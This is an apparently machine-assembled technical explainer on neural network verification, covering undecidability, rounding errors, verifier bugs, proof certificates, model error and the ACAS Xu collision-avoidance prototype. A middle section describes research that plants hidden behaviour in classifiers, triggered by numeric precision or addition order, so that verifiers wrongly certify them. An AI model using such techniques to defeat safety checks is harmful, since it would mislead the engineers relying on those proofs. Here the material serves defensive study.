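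The certificate benchmarks have at most six state variables, while a full quadrotor model has 12. If each variable is divided into ten slices, the six extra variables multiply the work by a million. Better bounds and a controller trained for verification can reduce that work, but running the computation for longer is unlikely to be enough on its own.

### What no algorithm can decide

No algorithm can decide, for every network controller and every starting state, whether the loop will ever reach a forbidden state. This is true even when the controller is a ReLU network and the plant just stores the network's output as the next state, because with exact arithmetic such a loop can simulate any computer program.

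To see how, let one state variable x store a stack of zeros and ones as a number between 0 and 1. In base 4, write the digit 1 for each zero and the digit 3 for each one. The expression

min(1, max(0, 4x − 2))

reads the top digit, since it gives 0 for a 1 and 1 for a 3. To put a new digit d on the stack, the network computes x/4 + d/4, and to remove the top digit it computes 4x − d. ReLU neurons can carry out all these operations. Two stacks and a finite set of instructions are enough to run any program, and the designer can make the state enter the forbidden region exactly when the program stops. A verifier that always gave the right answer would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

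The construction needs an unlimited horizon and unlimited precision. The question is decidable for a ReLU controller and a piecewise-linear plant over a fixed number of steps, because the steps can be chained into one finite network. If the equations of motion contain sines and the variables are unbounded, even a one-step question can be undecidable. Tools avoid that case by working on bounded sets and allowing "unknown" as a result.

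A valid certificate still proves that a particular controller keeps the system safe for all time. But if the search for a certificate fails, the engineer cannot conclude that the system is unsafe, and no general rule can determine how much longer to search.

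## Checking that the proof holds for the system that runs

When a verifier reports "proved", the result applies to a mathematical function. The deployed system is a program running on a particular chip, and in a closed loop it also includes a machine that the equations of motion describe only approximately. An assessor should check the arithmetic first and then the verifier, because both matter for every proof. The model of the machine matters only for claims about behaviour over time.

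### Rounding

Most verifiers treat a network's weights, inputs and outputs as real numbers. A chip typically stores them in 32 bits, or about seven significant digits, and rounds after every operation. From 2²⁴ (16,777,216) upwards, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 2 apart, so adding 1 to 2²⁴ has no effect. Working from left to right, a 32-bit chip calculates:

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ = 0, but 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 = 1

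With 64 bits, both results are 1. The computed sum therefore depends on the precision and the order of the additions. Graphics processors add many terms in parallel, and the order can change with the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed at once.

Rounding errors in either the verifier or the deployed network can lead to a false proof. Researchers demonstrated attacks using each in 2021. Zombori and colleagues built a network that caused numerical errors in the verifier's MILP solver, which then missed behaviour they had planted in the network. Jia and Rinard searched for inputs where the running network's output differs from what exact arithmetic would give. They found images that a complete verifier had proved robust, even though the running network classified a nearby image differently.

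For a normally trained network, the effect is usually tiny. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a formally verified robustness certifier that calculates with exact fractions. The certifier multiplies the size of the permitted change by an upper limit on how fast the scores can change, and certifies an image if the winning class leads by more than the result. For each of three image classifiers, Murray found 30 pairs of images that the running network classified differently despite a certificate, but these certificates covered only changes of at most about 2 × 10⁻⁶. For the standard permitted changes of 0.141 to 0.3, Murray searched around the certified test images and found no errors.

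Murray then altered the digit classifier by adding one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, the two changes almost cancel. But 32-bit numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so a hidden value of 3.14 effectively becomes 3.125, and the output layer adds larger errors. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of the approved images, Murray found another image within the permitted distance that the running network classified differently. A similar change to a colour-image classifier led to 370 false certificates, or 7.9% of those issued. The search was incomplete, so the true numbers may be higher.

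Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) planted behaviour that appears only in certain computing environments in *No Soundness in the Real World*. They added neurons that calculate sums like the one above and switch the network to wrong answers if the result indicates a particular precision or order of addition. One of their digit classifiers was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit. Another, run on a graphics processor with PyTorch, was 0.11% accurate when it processed one image at a time and 98.11% accurate when it processed ten.

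All ten verifier configurations in the experiment missed the behaviour triggered by precision. They also missed the hardest of the three behaviours triggered by the order of addition, although none of the computing environments tested triggered it. The precision attack is the more practical concern because engineers often change a network's precision before deployment.

All these large failures required someone to choose the weights maliciously. So an assessor should ask who trained the network and look for very large weights that cancel each other out, although a careful attacker could probably hide such weights.

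### Proofs that allow for rounding

The simplest remedy is to prove a slightly stronger property, with a margin larger than the worst rounding error. When a 32-bit chip adds n products in any order, the error is at most about n × 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of their absolute values. For a neuron with 50 inputs whose products have absolute values adding up to 100, the error is at most about 0.0003. The engineer has to track these errors through the later layers, which can enlarge them, and then tighten the output limit by the total.

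Murray automated this for local robustness. The winning class must lead by the original amount plus a bound on the rounding errors that covers every input in the neighbourhood. The check takes milliseconds per image and loses few certificates, except on one colour-image classifier, where extra measurements before deployment recovered most of those lost. A cruder allowance for rounding can make a verifier almost useless. GPUPoly, an older verifier that also accounts for 32-bit rounding, certified almost nothing on four of the five image classifiers in the comparison.

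The new guarantee holds only if the chip rounds each operation separately to the nearest number it can represent and the activation function adds no rounding, which allows ReLU but excludes the sigmoid. Murray checked the theory with Rocq, a program for checking mathematical proofs, but the certifier used in the experiments is a separate Python program that has no such proof.

Another remedy is to make the verifier copy the deployed calculation. Szász and colleagues proved that interval arithmetic gives valid bounds for the deployed network if it uses the same precision and order of addition as the network and rounds its bounds outwards. If the order can vary freely, some sums can fall outside the computed interval. They suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard. A network that runs on one processor core with a fixed software library is therefore easier to verify than one that runs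 on a graphics processor.

The assessor also needs to know which mode of a tool produced the proof. PyRAT's developers say that it accounts for rounding when it runs on a CPU, but they do not say this about its faster GPU mode. For large networks, NNV can use a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. Ladner and colleagues include both descriptions in their report on the 2026 competition.

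Fixed-point arithmetic avoids the problem of order because it represents numbers as scaled integers, whose sums are the same in any order as long as they stay within the available range. But converting a trained network to integers changes the function it computes, so the engineer has to verify the converted network. Where practical, enumeration on the final hardware avoids all these problems.

### Verifying the code itself

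ONNX, the standard file format for networks, does not specify the order of additions or the exact implementation of functions such as the hyperbolic tangent. A verifier for ordinary software could in principle check the program that contains these details. Manino, Farias and colleagues tested eight such verifiers on 912 C programs, from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters, in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025).

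One of the functions was SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), which never decreases in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, it returns 0.9375 at x = 15 but 0.93749994 at x = 15.0000029. A proof that assumes the output never falls as x grows would therefore be slightly wrong for the running program.

On average, the tools gave correct answers for 11% of the programs and wrong answers for 3%, so roughly one in five of their answers was wrong. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time, and giving them explicit code for the mathematical functions hardly helped. For now, these tools cannot replace a network verifier, but small components do not always need one. A function with a single 32-bit input has only 4.3 billion possible inputs, and Manino and colleagues found the correct answers for the activation functions by brute force.

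### Wrong answers from verifiers

Verifiers are large programs and contain bugs. A verifier can return a counterexample that does not violate the property, or it can declare a false property proved. A faulty counterexample wastes time, but running the network on that input is enough to detect it. A false proof is far more dangerous because people usually discover it only if someone else finds a valid counterexample.

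The organisers of the 2025 competition found that some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another, because the machines rounded differently. Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the results twice, once with no tolerance and once accepting counterexamples that missed a violation by at most 10⁻⁶. This small tolerance greatly increased the number of wrong answers:

| Tool | Wrong answers, no tolerance | Wrong answers, tolerance of 10⁻⁶ | Fall in accepted proofs |
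|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 382 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 18 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 2 |

For every tool, the number of additional wrong answers equals the fall in accepted proofs. The additional errors are therefore proofs that were accepted without the tolerance, not faulty counterexamples. These 433 proofs became errors because another tool had a counterexample that counted only with the tolerance. Most of these proofs came from SobolBox, the unsound sampling tool.

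Many of these proofs may have been correct, because a tolerance changes which outputs count as violations. In the earlier two-neuron example, the largest output is exactly 0.5, so the property y ≤ 0.5 is true. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, any input that gives 0.5 counts as a violation, so a correct proof of the property is counted as wrong.

The 2026 rules removed this contradiction. A counterexample's input must now satisfy the specification exactly, and the organisers calculate its output with a fixed version of the software. Only an exact violation can overturn another tool's proof. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool that found it still gets its points, but no other tool loses any. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on how the reference software rounds.

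Under these rules, eight of the thirteen tools gave 1,135 wrong answers in the main track. Agate gave 955 of them. Its developer reports a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples, and the organisers accepted none of its counterexamples, so most of these errors were probably faulty counterexamples. The other wrong answers came from NeuralSAT (94), nnenum (58), SuperSimple (14), ACT (10), SobolBox (2), CORA (1) and α,β-CROWN (1).

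The published totals combine false proofs and faulty counterexamples. NeuralSAT gave 86 of its wrong answers on the sentence classifiers, where other tools settled every query. It correctly proved all but 28 of the true properties there, so at least 58 of the 86 errors concerned false properties. It may have claimed to prove these properties or returned invalid counterexamples. Excluding Agate, the tools gave 180 wrong answers and about 24,000 accepted ones, an error rate of 0.7%. The true rate may be higher, because a false proof counts as correct if no tool finds a counterexample.

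SoundnessBench addresses this problem with networks that contain hidden counterexamples. In the 2025 version, every property was false, so any "proved" result probably indicated a bug. The 2026 version seems to include true properties too, since several tools each proved 14 of the 60. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples, Vibecheck 39, NeuralSAT 13 and PyRAT 7. SuperSimple found none, although it found most of the known counterexamples across the main track. A quick search that finds no counterexample is therefore weak evidence that a proof is right.

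### Proofs that a small program can check

Running a second, independently written verifier is a cheap precaution, but both may contain the same mistake. A better safeguard is a certificate, a record of the proof that a much simpler program can check. For the property y = A − B ≤ 0.6 of the two-neuron network, the certificate restates the earlier split on neuron A as two sums of inequalities:

- if A is inactive, adding A ≤ 0 and −B ≤ 0 gives y ≤ 0;
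- if A is active, adding A ≤ x and −B ≤ 0.5 − x gives y ≤ 0.5.

The checker confirms that the two cases cover all possibilities, that each inequality is valid in its case and that the sums are correct. It doesn't depend on how the verifier found the proof, and it can calculate with exact fractions. For larger networks, the certificate lists a multiplier for each inequality. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. Isac, Barrett and colleagues added this method to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022).

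A certificate for the third ACAS Xu property would cover about 1,240 splits per network. If each final case needs four multipliers for each of the 300 neurons, at 8 bytes each, the certificate would take up about 12 megabytes. Checking it would take tens of millions of multiplications, which would run in less than a second in ordinary arithmetic but take longer in exact fractions. The quadrotor stability run had 1.1 billion cases. Even with 100 multipliers per case, its certificate would take up 880 gigabytes. These estimates leave out the tightened limits on individual neurons, which a certificate would also have to justify.

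*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* proposes to reduce this burden by splitting the proof in two. One part shows that a simpler network has the property, and the other shows that the result carries over to the original. The competition does not yet require certificates for proofs, but its organisers list this as a long-term goal. A certificate rules out errors in the verifier's search, but it usually describes the network as computed in exact real-number arithmetic, so the engineer also has to allow for rounding.

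### When the physical model is wrong

A closed-loop proof can be correct and still not apply to the machine, because the equations of motion are only a model. Suppose a heavier load makes the tilt of the balancing machine from the previous section grow by a factor of 1.3 per step instead of 1.2. A tilt of 4 degrees, which the controller could correct before, then grows to 1.3 × 4 − 1 = 4.2 degrees, and the machine eventually falls over.

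To guard against such errors, the engineer can include them in the property. Let d be an unknown push of at most δ degrees per step and e a sensor error of at most η degrees:

for all x, d, e: if −4 ≤ x ≤ 4, −δ ≤ d ≤ δ and −η ≤ e ≤ η, then −4 ≤ 1.2x + N(x + e) + d ≤ 4

This holds for pushes of up to 0.1 degrees and sensor errors of up to 0.5 degrees. Without sensor errors, the push can be up to 0.2 degrees, because a tilt of 4 degrees falls only to 3.8 when there is no push. A smaller operating range allows for larger errors in the model. If tilts are limited to 3 degrees, the proof still holds with a factor of 1.3.

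The amount of added computation depends on where the uncertainty enters. The push d is added at the end, so the engineer can tighten the limits from −4 and 4 to −4 + δ and 4 − δ without giving the verifier another input to split. The sensor error passes through the network, so it does add inputs to split. A quadrotor model with 12 measured state variables would have 24 inputs instead of 12, and cutting each error range in half once would multiply the number of boxes by 4,096. In a reachability proof, a new disturbance can also occur at every step, so the computed sets grow faster and may become too loose before the end of the horizon.

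According to Ladner and colleagues, the quadrotor stability benchmark replaces the quadrotor's equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them, because verifiers can handle the network more easily. The 68 proofs that α,β-CROWN found therefore apply to the imitation. Extending them to the original equations would require bounding the difference between the network and the equations and including it as a disturbance. Extending them to a real quadrotor would also require an allowance for the difference between the equations and the aircraft.

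Engineers can't calculate that last allowance, so they have to measure it. In conformance testing, they run the real machine, record its state before and after each control step, and check whether the model with its disturbance bounds allows the recorded change. If it doesn't, they widen the bounds or improve the model, then repeat the proof.

These tests only sample the machine's behaviour. If 3,000 independent test steps all stay within the bounds, the engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 steps will exceed them under the same conditions. At that rate, a run of 50 steps could have an almost 5% chance of leaving the conditions that the proof covers. To be equally confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 runs will leave them, the engineer would need about 150,000 test steps without an exception. Wider bounds make exceptions less likely, but they also make the property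 harder to prove, and bounds that are too wide make it false.

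## A full case: aircraft collision avoidance

Researchers have taken ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, through all the steps described so far. Each of its networks has only five inputs and 300 neurons, and the aircraft follow simple equations of motion, so the system seems well suited to exhaustive verification. Verifiers can now settle every standard query about individual advisories within two minutes. But researchers examining the closed loop found that the prototype networks can steer an aircraft into a collision.

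### The task and the score table

ACAS Xu issues one of five advisories every second: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3 degrees per second. The system is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally without enough vertical separation.

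The choice depends on the five measurements from the first section (distance, direction, relative heading and the two speeds), the time until vertical separation runs out, and the previous advisory, which helps the system avoid needless changes of direction.

The designers did not write rules for each situation. They set penalties for near collisions, for alerts and for reversals of direction, and let a computer work out the best compromise. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, give the calculation. Let R(s, a) be the reward for giving advisory a in state s, T(s′ | s, a) the probability that state s′ follows, and γ a factor that makes the calculation converge. Every score Q(s, a) starts at zero, and the program repeats

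Q(s, a) ← R(s, a) + γ · (sum over all s′ of T(s′ | s, a) · the highest score in s′)

until the scores settle. The best advisory is the one with the highest score. (The networks that Katz and colleagues verified use the opposite sign, so there the lowest score is best.) The method weighs the risk of a near collision against the cost of alerting, so even a perfect table can accept a small risk.

*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) gives the size of the full table as hundreds of gigabytes. The table's developers removed entries where the scores vary smoothly, which left 120 million states with five scores each. The reduced table still takes up more than 2 gigabytes, while existing certified avionics would need a table smaller than about 120 megabytes. Newer hardware could easily hold it, but certifying new hardware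 is slow and expensive.

### Why there are 45 networks

Julian and colleagues first trained a single network with about 600,000 parameters, which needs only 2.4 megabytes. Its advisory differed from the table's in 2% of the states, compared with more than 6% for decision trees of up to 100 megabytes. However, the network took 50 times as long as a table lookup, which matters because the system may have to handle 30 intruders within one second.

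They solved this with the 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time until vertical separation runs out. The system runs only the network that matches the current situation, so it is slightly faster than the table.

In ten million simulated encounters with sensor noise, the probability of a near collision was 1.451 × 10⁻⁴ with the final networks and 1.472 × 10⁻⁴ with the table. The networks reversed the direction of a turn in 3.1% of encounters, compared with 2.7% for the table.

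The networks are a research prototype. In 2018, Julian and colleagues described the use of neural networks in certified safety-critical avionics as unprecedented. The standardised systems use tables instead. ACAS Xa, the version for large crewed aircraft, became an international standard. NASA flew ACAS Xu on its Ikhana research aircraft in 2014, and the standards bodies RTCA and EUROCAE published a standard for it in 2020.

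### The ten properties

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for the networks. The third, about an intruder directly ahead, was an example in the first section. The table below shows how much of the range of the five inputs each property covers, calculated from its formal definition, and Reluplex's 2017 results. The times are totals over all the networks it settled.

| Property | Requirement | Share of the input range | Reluplex result |
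|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 1 in 5,000 | 41 proved, 4 timeouts; 110 hours |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 1 in 5,000 | 1 proved, 35 refuted; 23 hours |
| 3 | Intruder ahead and approaching: "clear of conflict" is not the best | 1 in 40 million | 42 proved; 7.8 hours |
| 4 | Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly: "clear of conflict" is not the best | none (a single exact heading) | 42 proved; 3.5 hours |
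| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | 1 in 180 million | proved; 5.4 hours |
| 6 | Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 in 2,000 | proved; 50 hours |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | all | timeout |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 in 900 | refuted; 11 hours |
| 9 | Intruder near, after "weak right": strong left | 1 in 32 million | proved; 28 hours |
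| 10 | Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 in 29,000 | proved; 5.5 hours |

Katz and colleagues settled 166 of 171 queries in about ten days of computing. The competition uses 186 queries because it checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks. Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck each settled all 186, with a limit of 116 seconds per query. The 139 proofs among them can take as little as 150 seconds in total.

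Some refuted properties do not indicate a fault. Katz and colleagues accepted the 35 violations of property 2 because the networks are designed to favour the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. They had also left three networks out of properties 3 and 4. These networks apply when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft have at least a minute before they lose vertical separation, so an immediate turn may be unnecessary. The violation of property 8 was a real error. The network's output did not always match the table. Simulations had also shown this mismatch, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

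Even if all ten properties held, they would guarantee little about most encounters, because they cover only about 2.2% of the input range, averaged over the 45 networks. Nearly all of that comes from property 7, which applies to one network. Without it, the average falls to about 0.023%. These percentages are a crude measure, since dangerous situations also take up little of the input range, but the properties do not cover all of those situations either.

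A proved property may contribute little to safety, as Property 3 shows. It applies when the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they would meet in less than a second. A strong turn moves an aircraft sideways by less than 30 feet in that time. If the two are at the same altitude, a near collision is certain whichever advisory the network gives. The proof shows that the network gives a sensible advisory at that moment, but the aircraft needed the right advisories much earlier.

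### From network scores to an advisory

The advisory that reaches the aircraft also depends on calculations outside the network. In the design Julian and colleagues describe, the system represents uncertain sensor readings as several possible states, each with a weight. It runs the network on each state, adds up the weighted scores and chooses the advisory with the best total.

Averaging the network's scores over possible states can produce an advisory that no single run would rank first. Suppose two states are equally likely. In one, the scores for "clear of conflict", "weak left" and "strong left" are 10, 9 and 0, and in the other they are 0, 9 and 10. The averages are 5, 9 and 5, so the system advises "weak left". A proof that the network never ranks "weak left" first for any single state would not rule out this outcome.

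The system also adjusts the scores before choosing an advisory. For example, it makes "clear of conflict" less attractive after a strong turn, so that alerts don't end too early. With several intruders, it combines the scores for all of them. An assessor would therefore need properties of the complete calculation. Both the network queries and the closed-loop studies of ACAS Xu's horizontal advisories described below omit the averaging, the adjustments and any second intruder.

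### A closed-loop proof for a simpler system

Julian and Kochenderfer built a simplified version of ACAS Xu called HorizontalCAS, partly because the real system was not publicly available. It has 40 networks with 125 neurons each. The own aircraft flies at a fixed 200 feet per second and the intruder at a fixed 185, which leaves three inputs per network.

The analysis divided the possible encounters into 74.1 million small cells. For each cell and network, the verifier ReluVal checked which of the five advisories the network could give somewhere in the cell. This took 14.8 billion queries and 227 hours of processor time, or about 55 microseconds per query.

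The second part of the calculation follows the cells through time, starting with every cell 80 seconds before the aircraft lose vertical separation. For each possible advisory, it encloses the positions the aircraft can reach one second later and marks every cell that overlaps them. At each step it also adds the cells at the edge of sensor range, because a new intruder could appear there.

The set of marked cells stopped changing 115 seconds after the loss of vertical separation. From then on the set is invariant, so the proof holds for any length of time. The set never came closer than 1,046 feet to the own aircraft, which is outside the 500-foot limit.

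However, the proof assumes that the sensors are exact, the pilot follows each advisory immediately at exactly the expected turn rate, and the intruder flies straight. When Julian and Kochenderfer relaxed the turn rates slightly, the calculation could no longer rule out a near collision. They retrained the networks to alert more readily, and the proof then held with deviations of 0.2 degrees per second for both aircraft. Their initial attempts produced no proof for aircraft flying at equal speeds.

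Including position errors of up to 5% of the distance made the network queries about a hundred times slower. The proof then failed because many cells allowed both a strong left and a strong right turn, and the calculation could not rule out that the system would keep switching between them. A similar problem appeared in the system for vertical manoeuvres when the pilot reacted up to three seconds late, but a rule against repeated reversals made the proof succeed again.

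As with other reachability methods, a failed proof here means only "unknown". To find real collisions, researchers needed a more exact method.

### Searching backwards from a collision

Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran studied the original 45 networks in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They let the aircraft using the system fly at any constant speed from 100 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder at any constant speed from 0 to 1,200. Their other assumptions favour the system: the intruder flies straight, the sensors are exact, and the aircraft using the system follows every advisory immediately and precisely.

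They first added a rounding step in front of the networks, as in the enumeration method from the first section. It rounds positions to a 500-foot grid, speeds to increments of 100 feet per second and headings to increments of 1.5 degrees, so a single run of a network gives the output for every state that rounds to the same values.

The search starts at the collisions because they take up so little space. A circle with a radius of 500 feet has about 1/15,000 of the area of the system's operating range, which extends to 60,760 feet. The number of starting pieces is the product of the position squares, the steps for the two speeds, the headings, the previous advisories and the two types of vertical motion:

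4 × 11 × 12 × 240 × 5 × 2 = 1,267,200

For each piece, the program does the following:

1. It calculates where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, given the last advisory. At a constant turn rate the equations are linear, so this step is exact apart from a slight enlargement of the first piece.
2. It lists the rounded states that overlap with this earlier set and runs the network on each of them.
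3. It keeps the states in which the network really gives that advisory and discards the rest.
4. It repeats the process from the states it kept. If none remain, the system cannot reach this piece of the collision set. If one lies beyond 60,760 feet, the program has found a complete path from a normal start to a collision.

A path found this way may exist only because of the rounding, so Bak and Tran replay it with the original networks. If the replay is safe, they make the grid finer and search again. They prove that this process eventually either shows that the rounded system is safe or finds a collision in the original system.

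The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the replays confirmed that the original networks also lead to collisions. In one case, the network commands a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the own aircraft is too slow to get away. In another, the own aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path, and the network turns it back into that path, although doing nothing would have been safer.

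A third collision develops over 159 seconds. Shortly before the end, the advisory jumps from weak left to strong right when the intruder's direction passes from −π to π. These two values represent the same direction but are very different inputs to the network. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the collision. None of the ten properties requires the advisories on the two sides of the jump to agree.

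So a network can satisfy its individual properties and still cause a collision. The properties restrict single answers in selected situations, while a collision can result from a long series of answers that each look reasonable. Conversely, *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance* (Irfan et al., 2020) used closed-loop analysis to show that a system would not reach a collision even though its networks were not always locally robust.

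Random testing would probably have missed many of these cases. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters for each type of vertical motion. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 collisions on average. When the aircraft started at different altitudes and were getting closer vertically, the average was 0.07, so about 93% of such batches would contain none. The own aircraft never flew faster than 452 feet per second in these simulated collisions, but the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

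### Where the rounded system is safe

Most of the collisions involved a slow own aircraft and a fast intruder. Bak and Tran therefore limited the own aircraft to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and used a finer grid. The search then found no collision, which proves the rounded system safe for these speeds. The table compares this proof with the other two closed-loop results. All three assume that the sensors are exact and that the pilot complies immediately and exactly.

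| | Julian and Kochenderfer | Bak and Tran, all speeds | Bak and Tran, fast own aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | HorizontalCAS | ACAS Xu prototype | ACAS Xu prototype with rounding |
| Own speed (feet per second) | 200 | 100 to 1,200 | 1,000 to 1,200 |
| Intruder speed (feet per second) | 185 | 0 to 1,200 | 0 to 1,200 |
| Size of the problem | 74.1 million cells | 1.27 million collision pieces | 3.7 million collision pieces |
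| Time | 227 processor-hours | usually under a minute | 32 minutes on 128 virtual processors |
| Verdict | safe | unsafe | safe |

The safe speed range is not very useful, because 1,000 feet per second is about 1,100 kilometres per hour, faster than an airliner normally cruises. The proof also checks the distance between the aircraft only once a second. Two aircraft approaching each other at 2,400 feet per second can cross the 1,000-foot collision zone in 0.42 seconds, so a near collision could fall between two checks. Bak and Tran note that known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time by enlarging the sets.

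The backward search still takes little computing time. For the two fixed speeds that Julian and Kochenderfer used, it proved the rounded ACAS Xu networks safe in 61 seconds on the same 128 virtual processors. That is at most 2.2 processor-hours, about a hundredth of the earlier figure, although these networks are larger. The whole-domain proof for ACAS Xu failed because the property was false, and computing time was not the main obstacle under these idealised assumptions.

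### Keeping part of the table

Another approach is to use the networks only where they agree with the table. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour et al., 2021) proposes such a design, known as the Airbus hybrid. The hybrid combines the networks with a safety net containing parts of the original table. The table takes over in regions where the engineers cannot prove that the networks behave acceptably.

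This replaces a difficult closed-loop claim with many small queries. Each query checks whether, throughout the cell around a table entry, the network always chooses an advisory that the table gives in that cell or an adjacent one. The aircraft needs to carry the entry only if the verifier finds a counterexample or runs out of time.

The table holds 600 million scores of 4 bytes each, or 2.4 gigabytes. The storage limit of 120 megabytes is 5% of that, so these proofs must succeed for at least 95% of the table. This seems possible, since the single large network that Julian and colleagues trained disagreed with the table in only 2% of the states. But a proof can also fail because the advisory changes within a cell, and the aircraft needs some memory for the networks and for an index of the remaining entries.

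With 120 million states and five advisories, there are 600 million queries, which is a manageable number. At ReluVal's 55 microseconds per query, they would take about nine hours on one processor core. The ACAS Xu networks are larger and their cells have five dimensions instead of three, but even if each query took a hundred times as long, a single core would finish in 38 days.

Such a proof would show only that the hybrid system is approximately as safe as the table, which did not prevent every collision in the simulations by Julian and colleagues.

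### What certification bodies accept

Aviation authorities already accept formal proofs for conventional software. DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the main standard for airborne software, describes how a proof can replace some tests. But under the main standard, engineers are expected to trace the code back to written requirements, and nobody can do this for an individual weight in a trained network.

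The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) addressed this gap in a concept paper on machine learning, whose second issue appeared in 2024. EASA asks developers for "learning assurance", meaning evidence about the data, the training and the behaviour of the finished model. Formal methods are one possible source of this evidence but are not compulsory. The paper is non-binding guidance for early applicants.

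In 2019, EUROCAE and the engineering association SAE International began work on a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, numbered ED-324 and ARP6983. A developer who wants to rely on a proof should agree with the authority at the start on which version of the rules applies and which tests the proof may replace.

In 2023, EASA also published a report with the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace on using formal methods for learning assurance. Collins contributed a benchmark to the verification competition, with networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last. The networks have 60,000 to 262,000 parameters and take 400 to 800 sensor values as input. In 2026, seven tools settled all 62 queries, proving 45 and finding counterexamples to 17.

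These queries are easier than the input count suggests, because the robustness queries change only 2 to 16 of the sensor values. The robustness queries and the queries about whether the estimate moves in the right direction when a measurement changes both start from individual records in a test set. Only the third type, which requires the estimate to stay within an expected range for given ranges of inputs, does not start from a recorded example. For a maintenance tool that advises an engineer on the ground, this partial evidence may be enough alongside ordinary tests. A collision-avoidance system also needs evidence about the closed loop, and for the ACAS Xu prototype that evidence was negative.

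## Other uses with few inputs: vehicles, medicine, power grids and computer systems

Researchers have verified few other networks as thoroughly as ACAS Xu, but they have proved properties of networks for databases, power grids, aircraft maintenance, medicine, vehicles and malware detection. The table compares these uses. Coverage means the part of the operating conditions that the proofs include, and a dash means that no comparable running time is available.

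| Use | Varying inputs | Network | Horizon | Property | Coverage | Time per proof | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database index | 1 | fully connected | one answer | bounded position error | up to all keys | up to 12 seconds | benchmark |
| Row counts, video quality | up to 308 | more complex structure | one answer | bounded error, right direction | chosen ranges | mostly under 20 seconds | benchmark |
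| Power flow, linear model | loads on up to 300 buses | sparse ReLU network | one answer | largest limit violation | all loads in a chosen domain | – | research prototype |
| Power flow, full model | 22 to 402 | 4,000 to 680,000 parameters | one answer | violations within tolerance | near known load profiles | seconds to minutes | benchmark |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 2 to 16 of 400 to 800 (robustness) | 60,000 to 262,000 parameters | one answer | robustness, right direction, expected range | mostly near recorded data | – | manufacturer's benchmark |
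| Patient records | a few measurements | small ReLU network | one answer | noise tolerance | near recorded patients | – | research prototype |
| Cruise control | 4 | 5 layers of 20 neurons | 5 seconds | safe distance | one mild braking manoeuvre | 0.5 to 3 seconds | benchmark |
| Quadrotor | 6 | 3 layers of 64 neurons | 5 seconds | reaches and holds altitude | small set of level starts | 33 seconds | benchmark |
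| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 layers of 256 neurons | 40 seconds | speed limit | a quarter of the starting set | 7 seconds | benchmark |
| Malware | about 4,000 | 102,000 to 1.5 million parameters | one answer | same class after small changes | near recorded files | – | benchmark |

None of these proofs seems to be about a network in regular use. In several cases, a conventional program already does the same job and is much easier to prove correct.

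### Databases

A database index uses a key, such as a customer number, to find a record's position in a sorted list. Databases normally use a search tree for this, but Kraska and colleagues proposed the learned index, in which a neural network predicts the position directly. According to *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021), the main drawback is that the network's output can be arbitrary for keys that are not in the database.

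Suppose the stored keys are 10, 20 and 1,000, at positions 0, 1 and 2. A developer can test the network on all three keys and find that every answer is right. But a user may ask for all records from key 500 upwards. The search should then start at position 2, and the test doesn't rule out the network returning position 40 instead.

Let k₁ to kₙ be the stored keys in ascending order and e the largest error the database can accept. For a key k between two neighbouring stored keys, the correct position is always that of the larger one. The requirement therefore splits into one query per gap:

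for all k: if kᵢ < k ≤ kᵢ₊₁, then i − e ≤ N(k) ≤ i + e

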